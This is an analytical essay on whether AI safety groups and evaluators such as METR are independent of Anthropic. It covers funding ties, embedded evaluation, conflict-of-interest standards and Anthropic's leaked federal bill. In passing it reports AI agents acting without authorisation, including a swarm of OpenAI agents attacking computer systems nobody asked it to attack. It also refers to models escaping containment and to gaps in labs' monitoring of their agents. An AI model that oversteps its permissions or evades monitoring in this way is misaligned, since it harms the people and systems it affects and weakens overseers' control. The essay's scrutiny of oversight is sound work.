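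Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field. One percent of the founders' pledges is $1.1 billion, about 30 times Coefficient's grant to Redwood. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November, so these gifts can't have paid for anything safety groups did during the fights over state bills. But groups that hope for a gift in 2027 already have a reason to be tactful in 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar, were discussing the coming money by December 2025.

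Holden Karnofsky has ties to both the older fortune and the newer ones, as a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Anthropic's president. He has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He had left Open Philanthropy by the time Anthropic hired him, and Fortune (2025) reported the hire in February 2025. He then led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy, published in February 2026, which says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that this is difficult because Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

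### The network charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about catastrophic risk from AI. The map includes hundreds of groups, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. The donors have together spent more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy giving "by far" the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

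In November 2025 David Sacks used this research to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had bought Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers the donors talked about. That was a good reply at the time, but public attention to the larger risks grew sharply in September 2026.

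That month several conservative outlets also made this charge. Bass called the safety groups the "Anthropic Network" and wrote that METR, the evaluator, was "on Anthropic's payroll". Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, made a similar accusation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared the field to the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation. The foundation regards those experts as partisan censors.

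Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* gives the largest figure, a "$43 billion pipeline" with Moskovitz at its centre. Donors have spent $5.9 billion of this, and the other $37.8 billion, or about 86%, is in public commitments. Transformer had estimated the pledges of Anthropic's founders at the same amount when the company was worth $380 billion, so Bull Moose Project seems to have counted those revocable pledges as part of the pipeline.

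Critics are right that Coefficient dominates the funding of AI safety, that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and that people move between the funders, the groups and the lab. But these facts don't show that Anthropic controls the groups. To show that, critics would need an instruction from the company, or at least a case in which a group lost funding because it had displeased the company, and none of these critics has produced either.

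Bass needs neither, since he says a shared financial interest is enough. His argument is therefore a version of the dependence claim and should lead to predictions about how the groups behave, but in his post he makes none that could count against him. He treats every warning about AI as advertising for Anthropic, including Jacob Coxon's public resignation from the company on 8 September.

### Critics inside the safety movement

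Some safety advocates think the money has made their colleagues timid. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests demanding a halt to frontier AI development. Transformer quotes her accusation that Coefficient will not fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Coefficient could have turned PauseAI US down for that reason, or because it believes that street protests don't work or that a halt is bad policy. A funder with no Anthropic shares might have made the same decision, so one refusal is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient consistently refused groups that wanted to restrict Anthropic but funded equally radical groups with other targets.

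Critics in effective altruism make an argument that does not require anyone to act in bad faith. People who worried about AI joined Anthropic and became rich. The critics expect them to give more to organisations whose work seems sensible to them, such as evaluators whose tests fit into Anthropic's safety policy, than to organisations that want to stop Anthropic. Only the first kind would then grow, even if no donor asked anyone to keep quiet. Transformer quotes one commenter's prediction that donors who work in the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

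This is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic's employees want roughly the same things. In the July 2026 essay *The Flood*, Leicht calls the range of views among donors at the labs "astounding". Some want the labs to keep their best models for internal use, some want public releases to continue, and some want the government to nationalise the labs.

Leicht worries more that too few groups can take the money. Washington has only a few established safety advocacy groups, so donors with very different views may end up funding the same strategy. Leicht proposes starting more groups before the money arrives. That would also make it harder for any one donor to silence the field, as long as the new groups did not all seek funding from the same foundation.

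The prospect of a job may influence how think tank staff treat Anthropic as much as grants do. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic, or has friends there, has a reason to criticise it gently even if their employer has received no money from its shareholders.

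The Center for AI Policy, which had proposed permits for the most capable systems in 2024, appealed publicly for donations in the spring of 2025 because it was running out of money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in a series of essays that the movement's funders spent too much on research and too little on political advocacy, and that few of them had political experience. His account supports the view that groups asking for strict laws struggled to raise money. But he put much of the blame on this inexperience, which would have hurt a group like his even if no donor had owned Anthropic shares.

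### How funders and groups reply

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that it has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others do. He said of companies in general that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Bella DeVaan, who campaigns for stricter rules on charitable giving by the very rich, made a similar point to Gamboa about AI companies: "The fox can't guard the henhouse." They may agree on the principle, but DeVaan wants governments to do the research themselves, while Berger thinks philanthropy has to step in because governments move slowly.

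In October 2025, Coefficient also admitted that it has too much influence, writing that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other donors to "correct our blind spots". This is a fair response to Weiss-Blatt, but finding more donors helps only if they have different interests. If the new money comes from Anthropic's employees, the field will have more donors but depend more heavily on one company's share price. Coefficient invites outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, so some of that money might pass through Coefficient anyway.

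Policies on accepting money from AI companies and their staff vary. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have not published a policy on gifts from lab employees.

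A group without a policy is not necessarily deferring to the labs, since MIRI has none and is one of their harshest critics. The published policies cover gifts from companies and their staff, but not grants from a foundation that owns the company's shares. A safety group that refused all money from holders of Anthropic shares would lose the field's largest funder and perhaps Tallinn too.

The Center for AI Safety is the best-documented case of a grantee that opposed Anthropic. Its lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking legislators to weaken the bill. But Good Ventures made both of the listed grants before Wiener introduced the bill, so they don't show that the foundation knowingly funded opposition to Anthropic. A grant made after such a dispute would be better evidence.

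Transformer is a second example, on a smaller scale. Its main funder is Coefficient, but it still published Elmore's accusation and the warning that groups taking such money could look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". It disclosed its own funding in the same article.

### Who spread the attacks on safety groups?

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts warning about AI drew 173 million views. Dario Amodei soon published an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of AI development. A wave of attacks on safety groups followed. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project tried to find out who was behind the attacks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September in The Midas Project's news site, Model Republic, reports the results.

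Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", claims tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticism of METR. All nine predated Coxon's resignation but became much more common immediately after it.

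Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government, including accounts connected with Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Another was Innovation Council Action, a political group that does not have to name its donors and, according to Johnston, has ties to *All-In*. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

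Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He also found that people with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, posted heavily, as did a few left-wing commentators who regard safety fears as industry hype.

The analysis shows that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped to spread the charge. It does not show that they organised it, since one would expect a widely discussed resignation to set off a burst of posts without any coordination. Johnston also looked for accounts that attacked safety groups but not for accounts that defended them, and a similar study of the defenders might have found just as many people with something to gain. Johnston has an interest too, as the head of a safety group that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

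Later evidence of payment is stronger. In November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One post, labelled as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action. None of this bears on whether the safety groups depend on Anthropic's shareholders, because claims about METR, from Bass or from any influencer, could be right or wrong whether or not someone paid for them.

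### How to measure dependence

Critics and defenders have mostly argued from single cases, but researchers could test the claim properly by listing promises that Anthropic and OpenAI have broken, pairing those of similar importance across the two labs, and counting how often safety groups criticised each lab for them. Suppose there were ten pairs. If groups with money from Anthropic's shareholders criticised OpenAI eight times and Anthropic four times, while groups without such money criticised each lab eight times, the difference would be strong evidence of dependence.

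Such evidence would not be conclusive, because groups that already admired Anthropic might be more likely to apply for the money. Ruling that out would require following the same groups over time to see whether they became quieter about Anthropic after their first grant.

A second test is to compare grants. If funders protect Anthropic, groups that ask for binding limits on it should receive less than groups of similar quality that ask for voluntary measures. Critics within effective altruism have predicted that groups recommending binding limits will grow more slowly than the field as a whole over the next five years. They also predict that money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits. That percentage would measure how much the field depends financially on one company, but not whether this dependence changes what anyone says.

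Nobody appears to have published either test. The second is difficult for outsiders to run because funders announce their grants but rarely their refusals. The first needs only public statements, and now is a good time to begin because most Anthropic employees cannot give their shares away until the spring. Safety groups' statements about the company before then could serve as a baseline for later ones.

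## METR as an evaluator inside the labs

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what frontier AI models can do and how well labs control them. Kevin Bass's claim that it is "on Anthropic's payroll" is literally false, because METR takes no money from AI companies. But it works more closely with the labs than almost any other safety group, and since August 2026 some of its staff have worked inside Anthropic. If closeness to a lab makes safety groups timid, METR should be among the most timid, and outsiders can check whether it is by reading its long series of published reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI.

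### What METR does and who pays for it

METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It tests new models, often before release, on long software and research tasks. It also reviews labs' reports arguing that their models pose little risk, and looks for weaknesses in the systems labs use to monitor their own AI agents. In a progress report, METR (2025) said it would also regularly assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI.

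An evaluation from June 2026 helps explain why METR wants to work inside the labs. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model, and received only a little extra information from the company. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. As models become too capable for the tests to measure, an evaluator has to rely more on what the company knows, and therefore on the company's goodwill.

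Several laws, including California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit law, now assume that somebody outside the labs can do this work. Drafts of federal legislation, including Anthropic's, also contain rules on evaluators. If the evaluators are too close to the labs, such laws will protect the public less than they appear to.

METR does not need the labs' money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Labs do give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash and that METR could in theory resell them for many millions of dollars, though Gyges is sure it never would. If a lab stopped providing free tokens, METR could pay for a good deal of testing out of its $71 million. But it could not buy access to a lab's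 internal records, so a lab has much more influence over METR through access than through tokens.

METR's donors are harder to separate from Anthropic. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits there is no proof but suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior posts at Coefficient.

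### The offer in "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei proposed a much closer arrangement in September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that labs must improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

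Under Amodei's plan, labs would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Each lab would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of evaluators "such as METR". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other labs. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

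Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace, and can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, adds that the six employees can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses.

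Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, at least as far as direct payments go. It is doubtful that METR meets the operational one, because it cannot assess Anthropic from the inside unless Anthropic gives it access.

Three pieces of work that METR published within three weeks gave Anthropic different powers over the text.

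| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information |
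| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model, through an API, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |

The first review followed terms agreed before Anthropic's October announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation that Anthropic had a chance to edit the evaluation and that the work was unpaid.

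In the second case, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on it.

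Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They also can't separate Anthropic's safety reasons for withholding details from its commercial ones, since a detail that would speed up other developers would also help its competitors.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this kind of problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

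### Accenture's paid contract

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm rather than a safety group, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will test Anthropic's newest models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that neither source existed yet.

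Accenture was also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is therefore both a customer and a paid contractor of the company it evaluates, and a harsh report could damage both relationships. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, which is small for a firm with revenue of about $70 billion a year. METR earns nothing from Anthropic, but losing its access would hurt it more than losing the contract would hurt Accenture.

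Gyges wanted Anthropic to sign a legal agreement with "a real auditor" that had enforceable powers. But a commercial firm has its own conflicts of interest, as the Accenture contract shows, particularly when the lab chooses and pays it. Stanciuc also points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

### The case against METR's independence

Gyges considers METR's social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether under the same rules. The essay doesn't point to a case where friendship changed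 METR's findings, but that is a weak defence because such influence is hard to prove, which is largely why conflict-of-interest rules exist.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the November assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is enough work to study one question well but not to oversee a company, which supports Gyges's view.

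METR's lack of authority is harder to remedy. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisor. Gyges writes that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", but only a court can do that. METR can only publish, though, while a bank regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a broader objection to Amodei's plan by asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Gyges likewise accuses Amodei of proposing self-regulation in place of real oversight. The criticism fits the current arrangement, but Amodei had asked governments to make it compulsory for other labs. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five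 principles for legislation. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to please the lab.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman extends the criticism of METR to its whole profession. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR, that has published conditions for embedded evaluators. He finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

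Under METR's own test, a conflict of interest exists if publishing the full details would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman suggests that it would. METR wrote the test for its individual staff, and he applies it much more harshly, to the funding of the entire field. But an evaluator is useful to the public only if the public believes it, so he is right that appearances matter even when nobody has distorted a finding.

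### A job offer during an evaluation

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 19-page standard for independence, ends in a checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several gaps in it. One is in a question that asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Suppose an evaluator who earns $200,000 a year spends eleven weeks assessing a lab. In the fifth week, the lab offers the evaluator a job at $800,000 plus shares, starting a month after the report comes out. The evaluator then has a strong reason not to annoy the lab. But the evaluator works only for the nonprofit throughout the assessment, so the correct answer to the question is still "No". It would also be "No" if the evaluator had left a job at the lab a week before the assessment began.

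The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could do the same, and add a question about job offers and discussions.

One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the employment question. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's disclosures, so METR told its readers more than that question required. Disclosure lets readers treat the findings with more caution, but it does not remove the evaluator's motive.

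His second example from METR is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its May 2026 report on several labs, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it forbids the lab under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival lab from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the company. Bak-Coleman concedes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

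He also argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about friends and family, cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The last objection would apply to donations from Good Ventures if Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares.

### Findings that were unwelcome to the labs

METR's published work is the best evidence against its critics. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026).

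In November, METR found that Anthropic's next report, published in August, had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The public version said that AI had made the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

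METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

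METR's larger assessment, published the same day as this review, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's appeal to slow down.

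The contrast was awkward for Amodei, but the estimate may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares, and investors tend to like a business whose products improve twice as fast. METR's criticism of the August report is better evidence of independence, because it concerned whether Anthropic had told the public all it knew.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, after publishing similar findings about Anthropic in March. These reports come close to the paired comparison that would test the dependence claim, and METR criticised even the lab to which it has more ties. But one pair is too few to measure bias, and nobody outside METR can count any criticisms it decided not to publish.

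### The dismissals at OpenAI

What an evaluator learns also depends on how freely a lab's employees talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which the three dispute. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

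Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI punished an employee over contact with METR, as in Korbak's account, or enforced ordinary confidentiality rules, as in its own. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI probably doesn't regard METR as an ally. Either way, OpenAI staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR, which may therefore learn less than its formal access would suggest.

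### METR compared with a financial auditor

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because companies pay the accountants who audit them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think an auditor capable of impartial judgement. METR's own test is much the same. Applying the more specific rules for auditors of American public companies to METR gives a mixed result.

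| Rule for financial auditors | Would METR meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The audit team owns no shares in the client | Probably | Anthropic's criteria say evaluators should hold none of its equity |
| Fees do not depend on the result | Yes | METR takes no fee |
| Anyone discussing a job with the client leaves the audit until the talks end | Apparently not | One evaluator on the November assessment was in such talks |
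| Auditors do not audit their own work | Doubtful | METR advised Anthropic on its original safety policy in 2023 |
| The client does not edit the auditor's opinion | Not always | Anthropic could edit the Mythos 5.2 summary, subject to METR's approval |
| A public body inspects the auditor's evidence | No | No such body exists for AI evaluators |
| A company that dismisses its auditor must report it | No | No law requires a lab to report that it has ended an evaluator's access |

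Gyges's point about friendship also has support in finance. The written rules mostly concern relatives and money, but the SEC has applied its general test to personal relationships. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that two of its partners had grown too close to executives at companies the firm audited. The rules barely address Bak-Coleman's worry about donors, since accounting firms don't rely on donations.

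Redaction looks less damning when compared with financial audits, because auditors don't publish their evidence either. Investors see a short opinion, and the working papers stay confidential. But the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects samples of those papers and disciplines firms whose work is poor. A government body with the right to read METR's unredacted evidence could check METR's conclusions without revealing Anthropic's secrets to competitors.

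The last rule in the table would be the easiest to copy. An American public company may replace its auditor, but it must announce the change within days and disclose any recent serious disagreements. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that account. Anthropic could promise the same for METR without waiting for a law. METR would then have less to fear from writing a harsh report, because Anthropic could not quietly decline to invite it back.

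## Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak. They included Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53 a year earlier, when Anthropic also backed the bill. Around the same time, other critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. The leak let outsiders compare what a lab asked for in private with what it said in public, which they can rarely do.

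### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bipartisan AI safety bill, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had called licences "the wrong path" in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and introduced the bill in July.

Many opponents of the June draft thought it offered the states a bad deal. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.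 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

By October, safety advocates were presenting the FRONTIER Act as the better bill. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, made the fullest comparison of the two texts in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The table follows that comparison.

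| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must meet standards | Register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Fewer obstacles | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Later federal standards for evaluators | Possible | Only if Congress passes another law |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden |
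| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not expressly ruled out | Ruled out |
| Lab security, loss of containment, automated AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

### Evaluators without a licence

Both texts would make labs submit their models and safety practices to outside evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft let a lab pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

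Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected that without standards, evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Suppose one evaluator charges $3 million and interviews staff for two months, while another charges $500,000 and accepts written answers. If both reports satisfy the law, a lab that wants no trouble will hire the second. A lab might still choose the tougher evaluator to impress customers, and Anthropic gave METR more access than any law required, but legislators also have to plan for the least careful lab.

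### The power to block a model

Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to go to court. According to Stanciuc, it would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

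The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, pointed out that the text gave no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

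Calvin's point about the missing instruction is fair but probably not decisive, because the department would have to prove the danger to win, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore it afterwards. The word "imminent" looks like the bigger obstacle. Suppose evaluators estimate a 1% chance that someone will use a model within a year to start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but the department could hardly call the attack imminent before it knew of an attacker.

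### Preemption and the freeze on standards

Both bills would have overridden the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, while leaving child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a frontier model. If he was right, a bill Anthropic presented as a safety measure would have weakened an existing safeguard.

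The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change with the technology. This objection is strong because, as Hashim noted, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help the following year, and Congress rarely passes a technical law that quickly.

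Anthropic's work in the states makes the preemption clause harder to understand. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. The federal draft would have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation, probably including that bill's requirement.

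### A lab's fear of the government

The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credited it with good rules on how labs protect their systems, and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. He still thought it read as if Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He also thought the timing was bad, because Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before a summer of incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation, and stronger rules had since become politically possible.

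The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was slightly milder. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he called the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act that was stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

Hashim and Mowshowitz attributed the draft to Anthropic's recent experience with the Trump administration. Mowshowitz wrote elsewhere that the government could in practice already take a model down first and argue later, as it had done in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That experience gives Anthropic an obvious reason to want officials to have to go through a judge.

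That motive is self-interested, but it does not fit the moat theory, because a court hearing would protect xAI or a start-up from arbitrary officials just as much as it would protect Anthropic. The motive fits better with the other half of Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, in which a company weakens a rule that the public needs. The draft did not become law, so one can say at most that Anthropic tried to get a weaker rule than the one on offer.

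### Cimino's defence

According to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026), the leak put Anthropic "on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered the criticism on X that weekend. He said the draft put an existing Anthropic proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, into legislative language because policymakers had asked what that would look like. The draft left out other things Anthropic wanted, including the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, because the company was still working out whether they could become law.

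On preemption, Cimino argued that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said Anthropic wanted any preemption of AI safety laws to be narrow, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. His tactical reason was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation. But he admitted the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

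On blocking, he said courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, much as they can with dangerous workplaces, but that such a large power needed safeguards against abuse. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law, and he was willing to reconsider them.

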